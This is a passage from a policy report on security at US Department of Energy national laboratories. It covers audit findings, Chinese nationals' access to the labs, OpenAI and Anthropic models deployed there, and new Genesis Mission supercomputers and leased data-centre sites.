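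The following year's audit showed little sign of improvement. The DOE Office of Inspector General issued 33 findings for fiscal 2025, 13 of them repeats, according to its *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026). Managers at two locations rejected nine of the 73 recommendations, but the auditors stood by all nine.

An audit by the accounting firm KPMG also found that some of DOE's contracts and policies were out of date and lacked standard security terms for contractors and subcontractors, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). Because contractors run nearly all the laboratories, DOE depends on those terms to make them follow new security rules. The department did not have a complete inventory of its information systems either.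 It accepted all 11 of KPMG's recommendations.

In December 2025, DOE's inspector general warned that the agency had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cyber security, MeriTalk reported. By then, Los Alamos had been running OpenAI's models on a classified machine for months.

### The dispute over foreign visitors and staff

Many members of Congress are more worried about who enters the laboratories than about unpatched servers. In June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wrote to the Energy Secretary about Chinese nationals. They cited DOE's figures for fiscal 2025, as IANS (2026), in *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny*, reported:

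| Type of access by Chinese nationals | Approximate number, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Short-term visits | 1,900 |
| Long-term research assignments | 1,300 |
| Formal employment positions | 2,100 |
| Access to user facilities, in person or remotely | more than 5,000 |

The senators called this a "systemic exposure" of the laboratories. They cited China's National Intelligence Law, which they said requires Chinese citizens to help the country's intelligence services when asked. They also asked what DOE was doing to reduce remote access.

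The GATE Act would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 national laboratories unless DOE and the FBI cleared them. The government would have to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days. Representative Pat Harrigan took up the bill in the House in August 2026, according to *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026).

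The figures measure how much access Chinese nationals have, not how much they steal. Adding them up would not give the number of people with access, because one scientist might work at a laboratory and use several of its facilities, and so be counted more than once. The bill would have made no difference to the Los Alamos cases, because Lee and the subcontractor's employee needed clearances for their work, and foreign nationals cannot get those clearances.

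A ban could do more for unclassified machines, where foreign users may log in alongside companies with proprietary data. In May 2008, 688 foreign nationals had access to Los Alamos's unclassified network, including 301 from countries that DOE considered sensitive, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2008). The laboratory then took the less drastic step of moving foreign users to a separate network, the only one they could reach remotely. An Office of Science centre could perhaps do the same for an AI developer, although giving the developer a separate machine would be safer.

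A ban would mean losing talent. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reports that a White House strategy of August 2026 calls for attracting and keeping top foreign scientists in fields critical to national security. The administration's 2025 National Security Strategy had warned that relying on global talent undercut American workers, so its position has shifted.

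*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) similarly argues that AI companies can vet people according to the risk they pose and still recruit the world's best researchers. The GATE Act would leave less room for this at a laboratory. A developer could hire a Chinese researcher in San Francisco but would need a federal waiver before that person could visit its machine at Oak Ridge.

### Classified and unclassified systems compared

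In none of these cases did a remote attacker take files from a classified laboratory network. Lee and the subcontractor's employee had authorised access, and most of the other incidents seem to have been mistakes by staff. This is a good record for isolation, especially since GAO found weak passwords and excessive access on the Los Alamos network, which would have been easier for outsiders to exploit if the network had not been isolated.

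The comparison has limits, because the government would have strong reasons not to disclose a successful attack on a classified network. Classified systems also face stricter reporting rules, so more of their minor mistakes end up in the statistics. On unclassified systems, a company might lose a file without anybody noticing, especially where monitoring is poor.

Still, the difference is probably real. A model on an ordinary unclassified laboratory machine would be exposed to the kind of hackers who got into NNSA through SharePoint, while on an isolated machine the main threat would be insiders, including the developer's own staff.

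### Putting frontier AI beside nuclear work

In a commentary for CSIS, Jacob Wentz warns that a thief looking for a company's AI secrets might also pick up nuclear information. Wentz accepts that nuclear weapons systems are on closed networks, but points out that AI training, data storage and cloud collaboration often happen in less restricted places.

Partnerships also give attackers more ways in. DOE plans to share scientific data with companies and universities through a proposed American Science Cloud. Wentz expects attackers to target whichever partner has the weakest security, so they would not need to breach a weapons laboratory. Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China, has already used stolen software keys and cloud accounts to get data from valuable targets.

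The record supports this part of the argument. The SharePoint attacks hit NNSA because it ran the same software as hundreds of other organisations, and GAO had already warned about NNSA's subcontractors. But the added risk depends heavily on what the company and the laboratory share. A developer using one of Oak Ridge's existing machines would share storage and administrators with hundreds of other projects. A private data centre on DOE land could have its own network and staff, and the Paducah site is not next to a weapons laboratory.

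Wentz is also concerned that the United States might mistake such a theft for nuclear reconnaissance and retaliate when it would otherwise have responded mildly or not at all.

There is little sign of this so far. In July 2025 Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for attacks that had reached the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, and DOE publicly played down the damage. The United States answered the SolarWinds campaign by imposing sanctions and expelling Russian diplomats, a fairly normal response to spying. But both campaigns hit so many organisations that nuclear weapons were clearly not the only target. Officials might be much more alarmed if an intruder broke into a single data centre beside a weapons laboratory.

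The prospect of a harsh response could also deter attackers, as Wentz acknowledges. NNSA's role evidently did not deter the SharePoint attackers. They may not have noticed it, since hackers who exploit a common flaw often attack every vulnerable server they can find. Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish, and after the Kansas City breach it was unclear whether the culprits worked for China or were Russian criminals.

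Deterrence is more plausible for a government planning to steal one particular model, since it would know where its hackers were going and could weigh the consequences. The public record can't show whether this is true, because attackers who stay away leave no evidence. But deterrence comes from the same threat of retaliation that makes a misunderstanding dangerous, so it would be hard to get the benefit without the danger.

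Wentz recommends strict identity checks for the American Science Cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. Wentz also wants Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share threat information with the government. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (2026), DOE did what that law required in 2023 and 2024, though officials complained of fatigue from the number of warnings.

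These steps would make a theft less likely but would do little to prevent a misunderstanding after one. Completely separate networks for the AI company and the laboratory would help with both, because an intruder could not move from one to the other and investigators could tell more easily which one the intruder was targeting.

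## AI companies' models at the laboratories

Since August 2025, Los Alamos has run an OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. This is the clearest public case of one DOE machine holding both a company's secrets and the government's. Anthropic has also supplied models to the laboratories, and DOE is now helping to develop open models, whose weights anyone will be able to download.

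### How OpenAI's model got to Los Alamos

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. OpenAI did so at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a related model on the Venado supercomputer. These reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer.

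OpenAI began its list of uses with basic science and disease, and only later mentioned nuclear security, which it called "highly consequential". Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), by contrast, said at the outset that the models were for national security research and that Venado would move to a classified network, a move that OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

Los Alamos had already helped OpenAI assess whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Staff across the national laboratories were also using OpenAI's models for hundreds of purposes, including designing new materials. Los Alamos presented classified use of the models as the next step, so most of that earlier work was probably unclassified.

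Venado opened in 2024 and spent its first year on unclassified science. In May 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) quoted Mark Chadwick, one of its associate directors, as saying that the plan had always been to move the machine to the secure network. He said the move had happened quickly because AI was advancing so fast.

An OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases that same month, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026). The weights were for o3, a newer reasoning model than o1. Delivering them by hand avoids the risk that somebody will intercept the files on the internet.

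On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August, while the laboratory had described it as under way in May. Both could be right if the move took all summer. But if Los Alamos installed the weights in May and isolated the machine only in August, the weights spent up to three months on a less protected system, which would be odd after such a careful delivery.

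### What the model does there

Each of Venado's 2,560 Grace Hopper chips combines a conventional processor with a GPU, and the machine has another 920 chips without GPUs. It was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in August 2025. Vox gives its speed as about 10 quintillion calculations a second. That figure must refer to the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, so it isn't comparable with El Capitan's, which is several times lower but refers to the high-precision arithmetic of physics simulations.

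Venado has about a tenth as many GPUs as the 25,000 reportedly used to train GPT-4, so it would be a poor choice for a frontier training run, even though its chips are newer. Inference needs far fewer GPUs, because a single copy of a large model can usually run on a small group of them. Venado could probably serve many scientists at once and still have capacity for simulations.

Those scientists use o3 from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that people came to depend on the model surprisingly fast. A year into the partnership, the laboratory said use of the models on Venado had increased. These accounts are good evidence that scientists like having the model, but weaker evidence that it improves their results.

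Los Alamos planned to use Venado to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, among other things. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI might also help improve the weapons, for instance with explosives that are less likely to go off by accident or parts that are cheaper to make. Any results would probably be classified.

The move cut off several unclassified research projects, and Vox reports that this was a major reason for buying the Mission and Vision machines. The laboratory had always planned to isolate Venado, so the projects had some warning. Still, Venado had been open for only about a year, which shows AI developers how quickly a weapons laboratory can take a machine away from outside work.

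Nearly everything public about the project comes from OpenAI, Los Alamos and one journalist's visit in January 2026. In a reply to van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a commenter argued that most of the relevant facts would be classified and asked why officials had released these. The question is fair, because both partners had an interest in advertising the deal and neither would have been keen to publicise a problem.

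### Who controls the weights

The government owns Venado, and the contractor Triad National Security runs it along with the rest of Los Alamos. OpenAI presumably still owns o3, since both partners described an installation, not a sale. Their public statements don't specify whether the laboratory may copy or alter the weights, whether OpenAI can withdraw them, or who would destroy them when the agreement ends.

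For nuclear security work, OpenAI said there would be "careful and selective review of use cases" and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. It did not say who would carry out the review or whether OpenAI could veto a use the laboratory wanted.

The cleared researchers matter more here than they would in an ordinary commercial service, where OpenAI can usually monitor its customers for misuse and close an account. The company presumably has no connection of its own to an isolated network, so it has to rely on the laboratory and on staff who are allowed inside. The citizenship rule for clearances probably excludes some of the people who know the model best, and those who are cleared could not simply show a worrying conversation to their colleagues in San Francisco.

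Even less is public about updates. The only known delivery was of one model, in May 2025. A year later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, used Venado as an example in a letter to the leaders of Congress, but he still named only o3, which he called a "then-frontier" model (Lehane 2026). Los Alamos may have installed newer models without naming them, but a classified machine is bound to lag somewhat behind OpenAI's public service. OpenAI can give its ordinary customers a new model overnight, whereas for Los Alamos it would have to deliver another set of weights, by courier or perhaps through a one-way link like Livermore's, and the laboratory would have to test and approve them.

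Getting weights back out would be harder, and perhaps impossible if the laboratory had trained the model further on secret data. According to Vox, results from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests now serve as training data for AI. Vox does not say whether any of that training involved o3 or only models that the laboratory built. If it did involve o3, the new version could contain Restricted Data, and OpenAI might then own part of a model that most of its employees could not legally see.

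### What OpenAI's decision shows

OpenAI was willing to let a government laboratory hold the weights of one of its best models. This is stronger evidence of trust than anything in the record of engine makers at Oak Ridge, because anyone who copied the weights would have had the whole product. The arrangement also shows that a laboratory and an AI company can agree terms and get a model running on a classified machine in about seven months. That is quick for classified computing, although Los Alamos already had the machine and had planned its move.

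The case is much less informative about training. OpenAI delivered a finished set of files and did not need them back. During a training run, its engineers would have to watch the model for weeks or months, fix faults and change the software. At the end, the company would want to take the weights away and sell access to them. OpenAI does none of its own commercial work on Venado. It is a supplier there, like HPE and Nvidia, though its product is easier to steal than their hardware.

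There is no public sign that anyone has stolen o3's weights from Los Alamos. This isn't a strong test of the laboratory's security, because the weights quickly became less valuable. OpenAI has since released much better models, and a foreign government might reasonably prefer to steal those. A laboratory that trained a new frontier model would hold the weights when they were most valuable, before the developer had released the model.

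Lehane wanted more machines like Venado. In the letter, he asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of secure computers under government control, and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. He argued that the government should have the machines ready in advance because new models appear every few months, while computers take much longer to build. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, since a government with more computers can use more of OpenAI's models. Lehane asked only for capacity to run frontier models and did not mention training them at the laboratories.

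### Anthropic's models and the dispute with the Pentagon

An Anthropic model was used in a classified setting before OpenAI's arrived at Los Alamos. In April 2024, NNSA began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

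The testers tried to get harmful answers from the model, a method known as red-teaming. AI companies can do this themselves for many risks, but they struggle with nuclear weapons because their staff don't know which answers would help someone build one. NNSA's experts do know, but they can't fully explain it to people without clearances. A developer could not buy this testing from a cloud company. The testing requires access to the model, but it gives the developer no particular reason to train the model at a laboratory.

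In August 2025 NNSA and Anthropic announced a tool to detect people who use AI to get nuclear weapons knowledge for harmful purposes. By February 2026 Claude was also an everyday tool at some laboratories, available across Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 staff, and at Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Berkeley mostly does open research, so its use of Claude was almost certainly unclassified.

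Anthropic then had a dispute with the Defense Department over military use of Claude. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to fire weapons without human involvement, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The Pentagon formally told Anthropic of the designation the following week. The designation could force other government contractors to stop using Claude, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

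President Trump's order to phase out Anthropic's technology covered both the Pentagon and DOE, which includes NNSA. Agencies had six months to comply, a period that ended in late August. An NNSA spokesperson said DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's products (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

The government's approach to Anthropic was inconsistent in the meantime. In June some agencies wanted to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, but the White House had not given their technology leaders clear instructions for doing so (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon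 official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

Later that month a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to bar Anthropic from military contracts, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling does not settle what DOE should do. DOE does not appear to have published the result of its own review, so it is unclear whether staff at Livermore and Berkeley can still use Claude, or whether NNSA is still testing Anthropic's models. Stopping those tests on security grounds would be odd, since their purpose was to make the models less useful to people who want nuclear weapons.

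The episode shows that companies working at the laboratories face political risks as well as hacking. Anthropic's dispute was with another department, over military uses, but within hours it threatened the company's work at both science and weapons laboratories. A developer in the middle of a training run on a government machine would be much more exposed than a company selling chatbot subscriptions, because it might have to move or abandon the whole run at short notice. A lease on federal land might protect a developer somewhat better than a user agreement, which either side can end with 30 days' notice, but that would depend on the lease.

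OpenAI's promise to review how Los Alamos uses o3 also looks less secure after this. Shortly after Trump's order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would deploy models on the Pentagon's classified network. Salem reported that Altman said the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's principles on surveillance and the use of force. So the government will apparently agree to some limits, but it is unclear whether it would let a company block a particular use at a weapons laboratory.

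### Genesis-Science-1

The laboratories would depend less on any one company if they held a model's weights themselves and had permission to keep and change them. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* makes this case for open weights. A laboratory may need to preserve one version of a model for years, adapt it to a specialised field, and run it on its own computers.

DOE and Arcee AI, a small company in San Francisco, announced Genesis-Science-1 on 22 July 2026. It is the first open model planned under DOE's Genesis Mission and should have around a trillion parameters. Arcee said in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) that it had secured the computing power and would train the model, build the software around it and prepare it for release. DOE's scientists will choose problems, supply data and judge the quality of the model's work.

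This is close to the reverse of the Venado arrangement, in which a company trained a model by itself and Los Alamos runs it. The laboratories are helping to train Genesis-Science-1, but they aren't providing the main computer. Although DOE owns some of the world's largest supercomputers, it has chosen to have its flagship open model trained largely on machines it doesn't own. It is also inviting outside infrastructure providers to offer more training capacity, according to the initiative's website (Department of Energy, 2026).

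DOE has not given a reason. Its own computers may be too busy or poorly suited to a long training run by one user, or Arcee may have had a better offer. Whatever the reason, DOE did not treat its own supercomputers as the obvious place for a training project it actively wanted.

The laboratories can offer experience that is hard to find on the internet. Scientists often inherit old Fortran programs, simulations that stopped halfway and conflicting logs. Arcee plans to train the model in "workbenches" that recreate such situations, with the code, tools, partial results and errors that a researcher would face. The first workbenches cover areas such as materials science, energy systems and the modernisation of supercomputer programs. The finished model will work in isolated environments with approved tools and will not have general access to DOE's systems.

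DOE formally launched the wider initiative on 7 August and invited universities, companies and laboratories to contribute (Department of Energy, 2026). Contributors keep ownership of their material and set the terms for its use. Applicants submit only a description, so they can apply without handing over sensitive files. Reviewers check the rights to the data as well as its scientific value.

The schedule looks ambitious. Applications to supply text and code for the early stages of training closed on 14 August, and successful applicants had to deliver by 28 August. Examples and tasks for the later stages were due on 14 September, and DOE expects to take further contributions every three months. Arcee promised to release the weights, a technical report and demonstrations before the end of the year. That gave it about four months from the first delivery deadline, although it could start from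 the next generation of its own Trinity models. Arcee does not appear to have released any of this by early December 2026.

Arcee would also be working at a larger scale than before, since Genesis-Science-1 is planned to have more than twice the 400 billion parameters of the company's Trinity Large model. VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking is the rare powerful U.S.-made* reports that Arcee had about 30 employees when it built Trinity Large and committed $20 million, nearly half of all the money it had raised, to a single training run. The model is a considerable achievement for a firm of this size, but the leading developers employ thousands of people and spend billions on computing.

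Genesis-Science-1 will be neither proprietary nor classified once it is released, because anyone will be able to copy it. Arcee has to protect the weights only until then, and would lose at most a few months' lead if they were stolen earlier. The project could show that the laboratories are good partners in training a large model, but not that they could keep one secret.

### Reflection AI's agreement

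Reflection AI, another American developer of open models, reached an agreement with DOE in May 2026. The company will give the department models that the laboratories can adapt to their data, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, argued that scientists need full access to a model to understand and customise it, and compared a closed model to a rocket whose engine nobody may take apart.

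Reflection's announcement called the company the "foundational intelligence layer" for all 17 laboratories, although it had not yet released a frontier open model when it signed. Laskin said it planned to do so later in the year. The company had also signed an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems.

Under the agreement, Reflection will use DOE's computers as DOE deploys the company's models across Genesis Mission research projects, according to Axios. This most naturally means that Reflection will run and adapt its models on government machines for DOE's research. A broader reading would let it train new models there, which would make Reflection a much closer precedent for a frontier developer than OpenAI. But Reflection intends to publish its weights, so DOE would not have to protect them from foreign governments for long.

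## Shared machines and leased land

Reflection's access to DOE's computers is one of several recent deals that go beyond the standard contracts. Since 2025 companies have also helped pay for machines at the laboratories in return for some of the computing power, and DOE has offered developers land for their own data centres. Under an ordinary user agreement, a company gets some time on a machine that DOE buys, whereas in the newer deals it puts in money or equipment first and gets a bigger claim on what is built. The published terms for both kinds of newer deal are for unclassified machines and private buildings, so the evidence from them concerns proprietary work.

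The shared machines belong to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). The order calls for a platform that joins the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services and scientific data, including some proprietary data. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who used to work at NERSC, quotes the order's main passages, which call for enough computing for "large-scale model training" of scientific models. Those passages do not cover hosting an AI company's own product.

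### What a company can buy on Lux

Lux, which started work at Oak Ridge in November 2026, has the clearest terms of the new machines. AMD makes its chips and is investing in it alongside DOE. Oak Ridge operates it for DOE, as it does Frontier. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, Lux has more than 4,000 GPUs in over 500 nodes and supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half of those hours go to the Genesis Mission, and the other half to proprietary work by customers who pay DOE's user facility rate. AMD will use some of the paid half to develop and test its own products, and will open part of it to new public or private partners.

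Oak Ridge sells computing time on Lux. This is a big change for the lab, which has had few paying industrial users and did not intend ACCEL to be just a seller of computing time.

A paid project can start in any month and last from six months to five years, while the large competitions for free time make awards once a year. The customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six months, enough to run 400 nodes (3,200 GPUs) for 18 days or about 40 nodes for the whole period. Customers can spread their hours however they like and can run jobs that fill almost the whole machine.

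An AI company could therefore train a private model on 3,200 chips for two and a half weeks and keep the weights. Even this minimum purchase is 1.4 million GPU-hours, more than 17 times the largest free award Oak Ridge's director can now make on Frontier.

The total on offer is still small. The paid half of Lux is equivalent to about 1,600 GPUs running all year, and five customers buying the minimum would use it up, leaving nothing for AMD. Companies used the equivalent of about 6,400 GPUs on Summit and Frontier in 2024, although Lux's chips are much faster for AI.

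Ownership is less clear. Converge Digest puts the combined public-private investment in Lux and the later Discovery machine at $1 billion, but that figure does not show how much AMD is paying or for which machine. Oak Ridge's description of Lux does not specify who owns the hardware. DOE presumably controls it, since Oak Ridge runs it for the department. Lockwood understands that AMD will buy its time from Oak Ridge on some sort of cost-recovery basis, which fits the published terms. If so, part of AMD's investment may be a promise to be a large and regular customer.

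Under DOE's definition, a user facility also must not compete with what the private sector can supply. Oak Ridge argues that no other system offers this many GPUs without a long-term commitment. That claim is debatable, because cloud companies also rent out GPUs for short periods, though usually in smaller numbers. If DOE accepts the argument, the same reasoning could justify selling AI computing at other laboratories.

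### Lux's security

Although AMD put money into Lux, the machine uses the same DOE "moderate" security controls as Frontier. Oak Ridge plans to add an enhanced version of these controls for health records and for military technology covered by ITAR.

Lux and Frontier also share storage, the 600-petabyte Orion file system. Oak Ridge presents this as an advantage, because a scientist can produce data on Frontier and then use Lux to train a model on that data. For an AI developer it is a drawback, because any checkpoints saved on Orion would be stored with the files of hundreds of other projects. Oak Ridge's access controls would separate them, but these are the same controls it already uses for engine makers.

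If Oak Ridge applies the usual proprietary terms, the developer would also have to remove its checkpoints from the machine before the agreement ended, or risk giving the government rights in them. So Lux changes how much private computing a company can buy from a laboratory, and how easily, but has much less effect on how well the laboratory protects the results.

### From announcement to service

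The partners announced all four new machines within two days in October 2025. The table gives each machine's dates and its status in early December 2026.

| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | Date first promised | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | more than 4,000 from AMD | early 2026 | In service since November |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | a later AMD design | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 from NVIDIA | first half of 2026 | Late, with no announced start of service |
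| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 from NVIDIA | none | Planned |

Lux missed its earliest date by several months. StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* reported that it was still under construction in July 2026 and that AMD expected the first funded projects to start in October. Lux ranked 14th on the November list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). On 20 November, Amir's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) described it as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live.

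Even so, Lux took about 13 months from announcement to service, while El Capitan took more than five and a half years from order to classified work. DOE credits its partnerships with companies for this kind of speed. The partnership may have helped, but Lux has less than a tenth as many chips as El Capitan and uses a chip model that AMD was already selling. Lux also did not have to move to a classified network.

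The terms for Lux changed after it was announced. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2025) originally said the machine would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure. Lockwood noticed that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026, and Oak Ridge's current description names only AMD and DOE as investors. An AI developer negotiating a similar deal should expect some details to change.

Discovery looks more conventional. HPE will build it with AMD's chips to replace Frontier, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* gives 2028 as the delivery date. Discovery will run Frontier's software, so current users should be able to move easily, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). DOE has announced no plan to reserve half of it for paying customers. It will probably serve industry mostly as Frontier does, through competitions for free computing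 time.

### Equinox and Solstice

Solstice would matter far more to an AI developer than Lux, because 100,000 chips is well within the range of a frontier training run. Its terms are also much vaguer. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes a new model of "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry" but gives no figures for either. It does not specify who will own Solstice and the smaller Equinox, or how many hours NVIDIA and Oracle will get.

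It is more specific about what scientists will do, which is to train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science" using NVIDIA's software. This is the closest DOE has come to announcing frontier training at a laboratory. But open science normally means publishing the results, and the models would belong to the scientists rather than a company. A company with a share of the computing power might be free to train something private with it, as on Lux, but DOE has not announced whether that would be allowed.

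Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would go and exactly what it was for. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* has since placed both machines on the Argonne campus, with Equinox in the existing computing centre. Lockwood also guessed that Equinox would be a "dedicated region" of Oracle's cloud, which is a set of machines that Oracle installs and runs in a customer's own building. That would depart from laboratory practice, because a company's staff would administer a large computer at Argonne. But Lockwood expected the same of Lux, and Oak Ridge ended up running that machine itself.

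The public accounts of progress conflict. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. In May 2026 Ian Buck, an NVIDIA vice president, discussed both machines at a Washington technology fair, and NVIDIA's account of the event, *Powering the Next American Century*, describes Equinox as "being stood up now". Argonne's undated page still lists both machines as "in the planning stages", and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* says they are in the early stages of development. Argonne may have been slow to update its website. But if Lux was the first Genesis machine to go live, in November, Equinox must have missed its original date. It could still meet DOE's looser promise of delivery in 2026.

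DOE announced Solstice with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, but by May NVIDIA was planning to use its next generation, Vera Rubin. Buck put the machine's speed at 5,000 exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) and called this five times the combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers. That comparison is misleading because the ranking uses high-precision arithmetic, while Buck's figure is almost certainly for low precision. A fairer comparison is with Lux's 40 exaflops at low precision, which would make Solstice about 125 times as fast.

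The change of chips probably also means a later start for Solstice, which has no announced date. Los Alamos already has a builder for its own Vera Rubin machines and expects them to reach full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

Under the same agreement, Oracle gave DOE's researchers immediate access to NVIDIA chips in its own cloud. So the part of the Argonne partnership due to start first involved a company supplying computing to the laboratory.

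DOE also wants to connect the Argonne machines to its scientific instruments and data across the country. For a fusion researcher this is the main attraction, since data from an experiment could go straight into a model, but a developer trying to protect model weights would want as few connections as possible. The service that will link these systems is called the American Science Cloud. DOE's March 2026 slides on the Genesis Mission showed that a group of experts from across the department was still planning the service's cybersecurity and user vetting.

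Officials hope for "many" more partnerships between laboratories and companies, according to a Reuters report cited by SiliconANGLE. A future machine could have stricter terms, but Lux is so far the only partnership with detailed public rules, and those rules treat a company's model much like its turbine data.

### Data centres on DOE land

A company that leases DOE land gets no computing from the government. It has to raise the money, put up the building, buy the chips and arrange the power. The lease gives it a large site, possibly with good grid connections, and a federal landlord that wants the project to succeed. The company owns the machine and does not have to compete with scientists for time on it.

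In April 2025 DOE asked developers for their views on 16 possible sites, aiming to have data centres operating by the end of 2027. In July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Idaho is DOE's main laboratory for nuclear reactor research. DOE chose none of the three weapons laboratories.

The programme has since moved away from the laboratories. DOE took a year to choose Brookfield for Paducah. The full campus there is due in 2031, about four years after DOE's original target, though parts of it could open earlier. By the summer of 2026, DOE was still negotiating a lease at Savannah River and was not accepting proposals for Oak Ridge. It has also added Portsmouth, which was not one of the original four sites.

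Former enrichment plants make sense as sites because they used enormous amounts of electricity and still have some of the transmission lines. The power capacity planned at Paducah is more than 50 times El Capitan's peak demand. But a developer there would have no supercomputing staff, weapons scientists or classified network nearby, so the argument that the laboratories have decades of experience with secrets barely applies to a private building on such a site.

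Oak Ridge and Savannah River would be closer to that idea only in the sense that a data centre there would be physically near a laboratory. Proximity does not give a tenant the use of the laboratory's security team. Eli Lilly staffs and equips its own station at Argonne but depends on the laboratory for X-rays. A data centre on leased land might need little from DOE besides the land.

### Security in a leased building

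The tenant's own rules would mostly apply inside such a building. DOE's computer security rules cover the government's systems and those that contractors run on its behalf. A private machine holding only a company's data would be neither, so it would probably not need an authority to operate or an inspection by DOE's auditors. The company could employ foreign researchers without putting them through a laboratory's approval process. The GATE Act would not obviously change that at Paducah, since it covers the national laboratories and Paducah isn't one.

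DOE's rules would apply to any government work in the building, and classified work would need its own approved area and cleared staff. A guarded federal site might also offer some protection outside the walls. The amount would depend on whether the leased plot was inside the guarded area and whether the guards were responsible for the tenant's building.

At Paducah, Brookfield is between DOE and any AI developer. It is an investment firm, so it will presumably rent space or computing to others. A developer would then rely on its contract with Brookfield for physical security, and Brookfield would answer to DOE under the lease. Commercial data centres already work like this, and some are well protected. DOE's involvement would add to that protection only if DOE wrote a security standard into the lease and checked that Brookfield met it.

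DOE's announcement of the Paducah project contains no such standard. In January 2025 President Biden signed an order on leasing federal land for frontier AI data centres, which would have required applicants to submit a security plan covering staff access. President Trump revoked it that July, the same month that DOE chose its four sites, with an order on faster permits for data centres. DOE cites that order and one other in its announcement of Equinox and Solstice.

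So the land programme, as publicly described, offers speed and power without requiring stronger security in return. The Institute for Progress had proposed making that security a condition. DOE could still do so in a lease, most easily at Savannah River if negotiations there are still open. Once a tenant has spent billions of dollars on a building, DOE would find it much harder to ask for thicker walls or a separate network.

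### Who pays for the Genesis Mission

The executive order came with no new money. In the passages Lockwood quotes, it directs the Energy Secretary to identify computing that the government already has or can get through industry partners, and makes new funding programmes subject to available appropriations.

DOE announced $320 million for the mission on 10 December 2025, 16 days after the order. Lockwood argues that this was existing money under a new label. The money almost certainly came from funds DOE already had, because Congress could hardly have approved a new budget for the mission in 16 days. The package also supported work that predates the mission, including $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that began in 2001, and $16 million for the DIII-D fusion experiment in San Diego, which is older still. Some of the rest went to new parts of the mission, such as $40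 million for the American Science Cloud.

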